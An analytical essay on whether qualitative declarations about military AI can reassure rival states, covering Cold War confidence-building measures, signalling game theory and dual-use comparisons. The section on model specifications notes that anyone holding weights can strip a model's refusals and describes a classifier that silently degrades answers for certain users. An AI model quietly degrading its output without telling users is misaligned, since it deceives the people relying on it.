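# Declaring AI doctrine, safety processes and intended uses: can qualitative disclosure reassure a rival state?

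## What states can declare about AI when they cannot count it

Governments that fear one another sometimes exchange information about their armed forces, so that neither side mistakes an exercise for an attack or a precaution for a threat. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They are voluntary and, unlike arms control, usually leave each side with the weapons it already had. Their purpose is to reassure a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it.

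Much of the information that governments exchanged in Cold War Europe was numerical. Governments have few numbers about AI worth sharing, so officials, scholars and AI companies have proposed that states instead describe how a military would use the technology, how a developer tests it and what a given system is for. It is far from obvious that a rival has any reason to believe such descriptions.

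### Counts and briefings in Cold War Europe

Confidence-building measures took shape after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. The term entered diplomatic language after 1975, when 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to notify one another voluntarily of major military activities. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the practice from Helsinki to a Stockholm agreement of 1986, which added verification, and a Vienna agreement of 1990.

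Under CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), which NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral states negotiated together, every participant sends the others a return by 15 December each year. For each army unit down to the brigade or regiment, the return gives its place in the chain of command, headquarters location, authorised peacetime strength and holdings of each type of tank, helicopter, artillery piece and bridge-laying vehicle. Switzerland's first return, *Vienna Document 1990. Switzerland. Annual Exchange of Military Information* (1991), which the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis has put online, is a table. Outsiders can check such figures. Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes how, under later versions, foreign officers visit units to verify what was reported. Each state must host between one and fifteen of these evaluation visits a year, depending on how many units it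 has. Numbers also let the negotiators set a clear threshold for advance notice. The 1990 text requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks.

The qualitative example is a seminar on military doctrine, the official principles by which a military says it would use its forces, which the participating states held from 16 January to 5 February 1990. The OSCE, the organisation that grew out of these talks, now holds such a seminar every five years. A doctrine briefing contains nothing to count, but the states explicitly discussed doctrine in relation to the posture, structure and activities of their forces. The annual returns they agreed on later that year would give them figures to compare with those statements. If an army had called its doctrine defensive and then reported a mass of bridge-laying vehicles near a frontier, other states would have had reason to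 question its claim.

Even then, counting did not settle the question of intentions. Many states invoked the Vienna Document's procedure for querying unusual military activity in April and December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, and Russia invaded in February 2022. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the Himalayan clashes of 2020, but both sides generally kept to their rule against firearms. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the rule probably reduced the number of deaths.

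### Why AI resists counting

A defence ministry filling in a Vienna Document return for AI would have trouble deciding what to enter. Tanks can be counted because each stands in one place and takes a factory to reproduce, but a trained model is a file that a military can copy a thousand times within a day. Inspecting a machine from the outside does not help much either, because a drone that chooses its own course can look exactly like one that a pilot steers from the ground.

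Inspectors could count chips. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab convened, observes that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But it says hardware controls are also likely to fall short, because algorithms improve, users adapt existing models by further training (fine-tuning), and anyone can rent a commercial model or download an open one. For the same reasons, a chip total is only a loose guide to what a state can do with AI. It also doesn't show what the state intends to do.

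That second gap exists because the technology is general-purpose. A battle tank is clearly built for fighting. But Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that developers can adapt one base model to summarise intelligence reports, label satellite images, select targets or do ordinary commercial work, so possessing the model does not reveal its intended use. They add that lying becomes easier when a technology offers little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

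Private companies build most advanced models, so states would also depend largely on them for the figures. Romansky (2025) argues in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that private development makes it hard to judge how far along any state is. The companies themselves discover much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, so even an honest declaration could be wrong.

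These obstacles push states towards description, and so does secrecy. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) expects governments to refuse to disclose the limits of their military software, since a rival could exploit them, but to be more willing to discuss doctrine. OSCE states set a precedent in cyber policy between 2013 and 2016, when they adopted sixteen voluntary measures that included exchanging information on doctrine and strategy. Miotto also argues that such discussion is useful in itself. If a state sends a drone with AI navigation to patrol its border, the neighbour may care less about whether the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it marks a change of posture.

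This seems right about what the neighbour wants to know. But states share doctrine readily because it reveals so little, and a hostile state may find it just as easy to make a statement that reveals little.

### Doctrine, safety process and intended use

A qualitative declaration is a statement by a state or developer about how it makes decisions, tests AI or uses it, rather than how much AI it has. There are three kinds, and it helps to ask what would make a statement of each kind false.

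Political leaders, defence ministries and senior officers declare doctrine to foreign militaries and, in part, to their own. CNAS gives an example: "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively." If this means that the vehicle will never shoot first, the promise is false when the programming lets it do so, or when a secret order changes the programming in a crisis. Other navies could detect permissive programming by watching how the vehicle behaves at sea, but they would learn of the secret order only when the crisis came. Some doctrinal statements are even harder to check by observation. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea of an American "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if a nuclear strike killed the national leadership. If such a system were hidden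 in the command network, that position would be false, but there would be no outward sign of it.

Safety-process declarations describe how AI systems are tested and approved. Defence ministries and AI developers both issue them. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set rules for testing their most capable models and for deciding when to add safeguards, delay or stop. These declarations are mostly meant for domestic regulators, customers and the public, but foreign rivals read them too. Some make much firmer commitments than others. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure", and it is hard to name a single event that would prove that false. A typical framework commitment is more definite. The developer will run a certain test before release and will hold the model back if the result crosses a certain line. Skipping the test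 or releasing the model after a bad result would make that statement false. An auditable trace, such as a log, a test report or a signed approval, could show whether the developer did what it said, provided that somebody outside gets to see it. Governments have been wary of giving outsiders that access. The United States urges other countries to review the legality of new weapons stringently, but it does not share its own reviews.

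A rival who believes a safety declaration may also worry less about accidents but more about the declaring state's military capability, because thorough testing produces AI that works. CNAS raises this as the main drawback of spreading good testing practice.

Developers declare what a system is for in system cards, which also describe the model's limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Governments also declare intended uses when they present a research programme or product as civilian. The readers include customers and regulators at home and, for a technology with military value, export-control officials and intelligence analysts abroad. A typical declaration would be that a model is for civilian research and not for choosing military targets. This could be true when published and become false later without the developer lying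 or even knowing, for instance if an armed force fine-tuned an openly available copy to choose targets. Such declarations are also hard to check. Shoker and Reddie's workshop noted that system cards often document a base model that outsiders cannot obtain, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

### The rival's problem

An analyst in a rival state reading one of these statements wants to know whether the government means it, which is a question about its present intentions. The easier case is the one in which the government is sincere.

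But a state can sincerely make a commitment and later abandon it. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to hold submarines to the old rules for capturing merchant ships, which required submarines to surface and expose themselves to attack. A government could have accepted those rules sincerely in peacetime, but in the First World War the incentive to break them was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The analyst therefore has to guess at future intentions as well as present ones, including those of leaders who are not yet in office.

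The remaining worry is that a government may mean what it says, and go on meaning it, but fail to control the officers, companies and machines on which the promise depends. Puscas reports that states sometimes file incorrect returns under the Biological Weapons Convention because their agencies fail to coordinate or run out of time. With AI, only a private firm may know the facts, and a navigation fault may carry a drone across a border that its owner had promised to respect. The state on the other side may be unable to tell the malfunction from a broken promise, though the two call for very different replies.

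No declaration covers all of this. A statement of doctrine mainly describes present intentions. A safety framework is mainly about control, and a state planning to attack could still have one.

### What the proposals ask for

Such statements matter mainly because people have proposed relying on them. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for borrowing Cold War measures, but warned that these would probably fail unless states adapted them to current conditions. Longer lists of proposed measures followed, and descriptive statements feature prominently in them.

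| List | Measures that rest on description | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Statements of principle and codes of conduct; military dialogues; public accounts of testing; pledges of human control over nuclear launch | Rules for encounters between autonomous systems; visible markings; off-limits areas; shared civilian safety research |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | System cards; sharing of incident reports | Hotlines; watermarks on AI content; joint red teaming and crisis exercises; shared datasets and evaluations |
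| Puscas, 2024 | National AI strategies; exchanges on doctrine and rules of engagement; information on legal reviews; lessons from testing | Common safety standards; civilian safety research; work against proliferation; a UN expert group |

None of these lists centres on a count of models or systems, and governments seem comfortable with that. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates from a range of states scored the proposals in the last row from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Military exchanges on scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 and 3.5, and a new UN expert group only 2.5 and 2.7. These scores are guesses by delegates at a single workshop, and they are better evidence of what diplomats would sign than of what would calm a rival. Puscas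 doubts that national strategies by themselves do much for trust between adversaries. CNAS adds that a statement that plainly contradicts a state's conduct will "ring hollow" and may damage the norm it was meant to promote.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the descriptive measures are worth including. Formal models can show when a rival would be right to believe a declaration, given assumptions about what each side wants, but experiments and records of past leaders' judgements are needed to show whether real leaders reason that way. Where archives have opened, historians can compare a state's declared doctrine with its war plans, though so far this mostly tests Cold War governments and their nuclear weapons. Comparisons with other technologies are relevant to intended use because they show when outsiders have managed to tell civilian work from military. The European doctrine seminars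 provide more than thirty years of practice, but there is no comparison case to show what would have happened without them. For AI itself, government texts and safety frameworks show how definite the promises are, and developers' conduct shows whether they kept them. Technical trials of verification can establish how much of this an outsider could confirm independently.

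## Formal theory: when a rival should believe a declaration

Game theorists model the rival's problem with a speaker who knows something about itself that a listener wants to know. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then decides what to do. Theorists call the hidden fact the speaker's type, which here means a state's intentions. In the simplest version, a state is either benign or hostile, and its rival starts with a rough estimate of how likely each is.

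### When words carry information

Suppose the rival puts the chance that the speaker is benign at 0.5, and the speaker declares that its military AI will never strike first. If benign and hostile states would both make this declaration, hearing it gives the rival no information and the estimate stays at 0.5. Now suppose that a benign state would always make it but a hostile state would do so only 40% of the time. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate:

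0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

The wording is the same in both cases. The estimate rises only because hostile states often stay silent.

Whether 0.71 is high enough depends on what the rival would otherwise do. Suppose the rival would lose 30 units by fighting a preventive war and 100 by falling victim to a hostile state later. It would then prefer war whenever it put the chance of hostility above 0.3. The declaration lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.29, which prevents a war even though the rival is still unsure what the speaker intends. A more suspicious rival, which initially gave the speaker a 0.2 chance of being benign, would raise that to only about 0.38 and would still attack.

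The example doesn't explain why a hostile state would ever stay silent. If declaring restraint has no downside and being trusted is useful, it should declare every time, which returns the estimate to 0.5. This is the problem with cheap talk, meaning statements that take no effort to make and carry no penalty if false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that a listener can always rationally ignore such statements. If the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and the listener then has no reason to pay attention. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people behave this way, because real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them believed.

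A rival can sometimes believe a declaration even when there is no penalty for lying. For example, a navy might announce that its uncrewed ships will always pass oncoming vessels on the right. It wants other navies to believe this only if it is true, since a false belief could cause a collision. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling. The announcement is also self-committing, because once other captains expect the ships to keep right, the navy has a good reason to make sure they do.

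Promises of restraint are usually harder to trust. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Two states deciding whether to keep AI out of their nuclear warning systems could be in this position, each willing to hold back but afraid of being the only one. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing but not self-signalling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits does better, 8 against 7, if the other believes the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would help a good deal. The hunters would need a lot of reassurance, since with these payoffs each should hunt the stag only if at least 87.5% sure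 that the other will too.

Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Neither has a reason to keep its own promise, or to cooperate even if it believes the other's promise.

When two states' interests partly align, a vague declaration can be credible even if a precise one can't. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 with a model in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Suppose a state's restraint lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and each state would like to seem 0.1 more restrained than it is. No state can credibly announce its exact level, because the rival would expect any figure to be inflated. But two vague messages can still work. If states below 0.3 admit to low restraint and the rest claim high restraint, the rival's best estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A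 state at 0.3 wants the rival to think 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. States below 0.3 prefer the lower estimate because the higher one would exaggerate their restraint by more than they want, and states above 0.3 prefer the higher one. Once the wish to exaggerate reaches 0.25, the rival can no longer believe even these vague messages.

This modestly supports doctrine talks. A statement of doctrine may be vague because no one could believe a more detailed one, and pressing for detail could produce only worthless detail.

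### Four kinds of cost

Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five reasons to believe a speaker who wants something, including common interest and costly signals. A costly signal is an act or pledge whose cost gives a rival reason to believe it, because a hostile state would be less willing to bear that cost. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon divided these signals into two kinds. A state sinks costs when it pays at once and cannot get the money back. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty later only if it breaks its word. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating two ideas that scholars had often confused, signalling (by sinking costs) and commitment (by tying hands).

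Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what it does next. Separating these differences gives four kinds, Fearon's two and two more. Installment costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. The state incurs reducible costs now but can recover some of the value by doing what it said it would.

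*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state or company pays | Does it pay less by keeping its word? | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in test facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for chips in data centres |
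| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can offset the cost | More interpretable models; work on standards; alternative designs |

The list is a useful set of options, but it gives some of them too much credit. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish the government for breaking its word. Otherwise the statement is cheap talk. Test facilities are expensive, but a hostile military would want them too. CSET also defines costly signals as ones whose senders are penalized if they back down, which describes tied hands well but not sunk costs, which senders incur regardless. A rival should judge a step by how much more it would cost a hostile state than a benign one, not by its total cost.

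CSET's case studies of military autonomy, government promotion of "democratic AI" and the release of large language models show how easily a signal with real drawbacks for its sender can convey the wrong message or none. American statements that link AI to human rights risk a breach with partners who don't share those principles, and they invite charges of hypocrisy. Washington does face these drawbacks, but a rival learns little from them about whether the United States would attack. Researchers received OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 well, but it was less effective as a signal of the company's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

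### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon and Quek developed their ideas mainly for threats, where a state wants to prove its resolve to fight. Quek's experiments, in which only reducible costs made a signal more believable when the cost was low, also tested a threat of war. Quek's standard example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, which costs money now but makes a later war less painful. The AI equivalent might be hardened backup data centres, which would hardly reassure a nervous rival. To reassure a rival, a state instead needs a signal whose cost it recovers by holding back.

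Andrew Kydd distinguishes bargaining over a known conflict of interest from reassurance, which aims to keep the conflict from arising. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes the usual model of reassurance, in which each state is unsure whether the other prefers mutual cooperation, as in the stag hunt, or prefers to exploit a cooperative partner, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A state can show that it prefers cooperation by making a gesture that would require an exploiter to give up too much.

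Suppose a state withdraws its autonomous strike drones from a disputed border and keeps only short-range interceptors. Being trusted afterwards is worth 10 to the state. A benign state loses 4 by withdrawing the drones, because its defences are a little weaker, while a hostile state loses 15, because it gives up a planned attack. Only a benign state gains overall, so a rival that sees the withdrawal can infer that the state is benign.

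The benign state still loses 4 by giving up the drones. A government that really intends to fight can stake its reputation on a threat without losing anything, because it never expects to back down. Yoder argues that a state that honestly wants to reassure a rival usually has no such option. Giving up forces, accepting lopsided arms control or buying only defensive weapons leaves it more exposed, sometimes to third countries outside the dispute. If the benign state lost 11 instead of 4 by giving up the drones, it would keep them, and the rival could no longer tell it from a hostile one.

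Making a promise public doesn't easily make it credible either. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but survey experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they would punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Allies could object, but their objections matter only if the state needs them and they could plausibly find other partners.

A rival also has to work out what a signal is about. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because of its cyber capabilities. Selected technology partners got access so that defenders could prepare. Giving up public sales is costly, so a foreign analyst could reasonably take it as evidence that the company is cautious. But the analyst could also conclude that a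 group picked by an American company now had a powerful cyber tool. The company's caution about misuse is very weak evidence of how the American government would use the same capability. Yoder calls this ambiguity over issues and argues that it is worse in reassurance, because a hostile state gains by letting others mistake cooperation on something minor for cooperation on everything.

### Making it pay to keep a promise

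Costly signals help a rival work out which type it faces. Self-binding takes a different approach and tries to make a hostile state behave like a benign one. If p is the chance that somebody detects a broken promise, L the penalty that would follow and G the gain from cheating, a hostile state keeps its word only if

p × L ≥ G

If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must be at least 100. If the chance of detection is one in two, a penalty of 20 is enough.

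Both types would make and keep a promise backed in this way, so the rival would learn nothing about which type it faces, and its estimate in the example above would stay at 0.5. The rival could still relax, because the hostile state no longer gains by acting on its intentions. A safety framework or doctrine seminar is unlikely to prove what a government privately wants, but qualitative declarations might still help if they gave outsiders something to check and left a state worse off for violating them.

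Improving detection is usually better than raising the penalty, provided that it doesn't also produce more false alarms. Inspectors make mistakes, and a larger penalty also falls on any benign state they wrongly accuse. If they wrongly accused an honest state 5% of the time, its expected loss would be 5 with a penalty of 100 and 1 with a penalty of 20.

The condition also assumes that a state is a single actor that calculates as its rival expects. But a government that thinks it can hide a programme will use a lower p than its rival does. The condition also doesn't cover promises that companies or officers break against the government's wishes. And L is a real penalty only if someone will still be strong enough to impose it.

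### If AI shifts the balance of power

That last assumption is the weakest when the technology could make one state dominant. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which American AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way on everything. They ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use this advantage to "trample" them, the paper's word for threatening a country's survival. A rival that expected to be trampled might start a preventive war while it still could.

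The model has four steps. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It gives something up to send a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to go to war. If there is no war, the United States gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it. War is bad for both sides, but the rival prefers it to having that advantage used against it.

Sunk costs fail completely in this model. Suppose war still costs each side 30, and trampling the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would burn up to 30 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would burn up to 80, because it would both avoid the war and gain the 50. It would therefore match any amount the restrained government was willing to burn. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Giving up the drones on the border would also fail to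 reassure if being trusted were worth 20 to a hostile state, because that state would then give up its drones too and wait for a better opportunity.

This result follows from assuming that both types of government want to avoid the preventive war and that using the advantage once it arrives carries almost no risk. If using it against a nuclear-armed rival remained dangerous, the advantage would be worth less to the aggressive government, which would give up less to get it.

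Tied hands do better in principle. Patell and Guest find that both types will hold back if the penalty for breaking the pledge is at least as large as the prize. This is the condition p × L ≥ G when detection is certain. But the expected growth in American power raises the prize and lowers the penalty, which they call the power shift problem. If the prize rises from 10 to 1,000, then at even odds of detection the penalty has to rise from 20 to 2,000. Yet a state that no longer needs trading partners or allies has less to fear from their anger. Yoder describes a milder version in the early 2000s, when China cooperated with American-led institutions. American observers couldn't infer much from this, because a China with hostile plans would also have cooperated while it was weaker.

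Reducible costs don't depend on voters or allies to punish a broken promise. The United States could, for example, house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements among the more promising, but they note that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and that any politically acceptable deposit might be too small.

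Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift problem", in which a government's intentions change after an election or under the temptation that comes with power. If the rival would lose 30 in a war and 100 by being trampled, it will tolerate at most a 0.3 chance that a restrained America turns aggressive later, even if it is sure that America is restrained today. Patell and Guest argue that a type shift can make a tied-hands pledge fail. This seems hasty, because a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government today would also stop a restrained government that became aggressive tomorrow, unless the new leaders wanted the prize more or feared the penalty less. The problem is worst for signals that reveal only present intentions, as most statements of doctrine do.

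So far we have assumed the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance once they drop that assumption. Suppose a rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. If the rival is sure that Washington would use the advantage, it puts its risk of being trampled at 36%, and with a threshold of 30% it attacks. Reassurance only has to lower its belief that Washington would use the advantage to 80% for the risk to fall to 29%. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, reassurance would have to lower that belief to 30%.

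There are good grounds for such uncertainty. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because no one could test a disarming first strike in realistic conditions and the defender has decoys, randomisation and other delivery systems. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape retaliation could still attack, so the case for reassurance doesn't depend on the advantage being real.

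### Model specifications, usage rules and war powers

Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk that can support stronger measures. Several of the stronger measures they propose are themselves declarations, to which they try to attach a cost.

They begin with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they intend an AI system to behave. A specification could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that the system would refuse to help violate it. These are mostly company documents, but rivals may not distinguish sharply between company and state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

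A specification is a weak promise about behaviour. Training doesn't reliably make a model follow it, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can cheaply remove its refusals. Developers can also change what users get after training. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, published in June 2026, which described a separate classifier that would silently degrade the model's answers if it detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this, but a government could do something similar secretly. So a foreign analyst who reads an excellent specification still doesn't know what the military's copy will do. Patell and Guest argue only that the document would be some evidence of American values even if officials could get round it, which seems right.

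Internal usage rules would address part of the problem. The government could limit access to models whose guarantees it had removed, audit each removal and require a public process for changing the specification. Patell and Guest expect these rules to add only a small penalty, mostly through friction and embarrassment. They may undervalue the public process. If officials had to announce a change before making it, a rival would have time to respond, which is useful even if the penalty is small. This works only if the rules cover classified systems and someone outside the executive branch can check that officials follow them.

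The war powers proposals target the decision to attack. American presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, reporting within 48 hours and stopping within 60 days. A law requiring consultation before any first strike would give opponents a chance to object and would make going ahead politically riskier. It would also outlast the president who signed it, so it is one of the few proposals that deal directly with type shift.

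The drafting would matter a great deal. A consultation bill introduced in 2014, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert action is another gap. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes delay it as long as he or she reports in "a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. Even then, a foreign government couldn't see much of the oversight, because it would happen in secret.

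They also identify a risk in declaring restraint at all. If the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to promise restraint with a new class of AI weapon, a rival might conclude that the weapon was nearly ready.

### Rivals that hedge instead of attacking

Patell and Guest build their model around preventive war, which is the extreme response. A worried government is more likely to increase spending on its own AI, restrict trade or test less carefully to keep up. Yoder notes that American uncertainty about China led to this kind of competitive hedging rather than to war. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, expects companies and militaries to cut more corners on safety if they can't credibly show one another that they are not a threat.

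These responses cost much less than a war, so they are harder to prevent. A rival facing a war that costs 30 and a threat worth 100 would go to war only if the chance of hostility were above 0.3. If it could protect itself equally well by spending 5 on a military AI programme, it would start the programme at any chance above 0.05. The declaration that raised its trust from 0.5 to 0.71 left a 0.29 chance of hostility, which is low enough to prevent the war but not the arms race.

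## Comparisons across technologies: can civilian use be told from military use?

A penalty deters a state from breaking its word only if others are likely to notice the breach. When a government declares that an AI system is civilian, the chance of noticing a breach depends on whether military use would look different from outside. Governments have faced, and sometimes solved, this problem with rockets, reactors and satellites.

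### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling AI "dual-use" explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the label with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, is produced differently or operates in different places, or when converting between the two takes a long time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap.

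If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to be sure that its rival is keeping an agreement. But if the technology is widely used, close monitoring also shows foreign inspectors a great deal unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect agreements to fail when distinguishability is low and integration is high, a combination they call the dead zone.

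To test this, they listed all 24 technologies that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They split some of these by period because the technology had changed so much, which gave 29 episodes. They scored each episode high or low on both variables, then looked at whether states had reached an agreement and how states monitored it.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
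|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites |
| Low | Low | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| High | High | Agreement possible with few or no inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Low | High | Dead zone | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones after 2006; satellites after 1970 |

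By the authors' own rating, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

### Rockets, satellites and reactors

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space exploration. The United States demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT talks.

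Civilian and military uses of spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. American intelligence could generally identify the purpose of early satellites, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The American position was that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". This declaration of intended use turned out to be true, but American officials struggled to find a way for Moscow to check it.

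The best evidence in the study is the contrast between two negotiations involving the United States and the Soviet Union. They signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were stalling, so poor relations can't fully explain why those talks stalled.

Nuclear power shows that a state can convince others that its technology is for civilian use even when it could also serve a military purpose. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Yet states accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was possible because an inspector who sees everything in a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections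 would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack.

### What an inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) formally models the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

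A simplified example shows how the two variables matter. As before, a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if caught, so its rival needs a 50% chance of catching it to deter cheating. Cheating here means secretly turning a civilian technology to military use. Each site the state opens to inspectors raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points, and the agreement is worth 6 to the state.

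If military and civilian uses look alike, spies alone might give the rival a 10% chance of detecting military use, so the state would have to open four sites. With a niche technology, each site might expose secrets worth 0.5, for a total loss of 2, and the state would agree to open them. With a technology used throughout its armed forces, each site might expose secrets worth 2, for a total loss of 8, and the state would refuse. If military use looked different enough for spies to have a 40% chance of detecting it, the state would need to open only one site and would agree in either case.

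A state may therefore refuse inspection even when it is innocent. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but the remaining suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

AI data centres present the same difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking its workload could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even summary records might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a rival that stores them and later analyses them with better AI. A state that fears this will disclose less, which makes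 its rival more suspicious and likely to demand more. Audit methods that protect secrets might help, but Daley considers them unproven against a hostile state.

### Foundation models at four stages

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, looks more closely at foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. ("GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology.) Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues that how easily civilian use can be told from military use varies over a model's development, and rates this separately for inputs, capabilities, system uses and deployment.

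A state could make a claim about inputs, saying that certain data, algorithms and chips are for building civilian models. Outsiders can sometimes detect a large training run from its power use and heat, and they can track sales of the machines that make advanced chips, but neither shows what the model is for. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data and low to medium for computing power. Fine-tuning data would reveal the most, since a retailer has no obvious need for satellite images of missile launchers, but outsiders would see these data only if the developer shared them.

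A state could claim that a model's capabilities suit it to civilian work but not to military work. Anyone with access can test what the model does well, but the results are weak evidence of its purpose. Long-term planning is useful to both generals and airlines, and a model for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage. Hickey expects the distinction between civilian and military capabilities to fade as models become more general.

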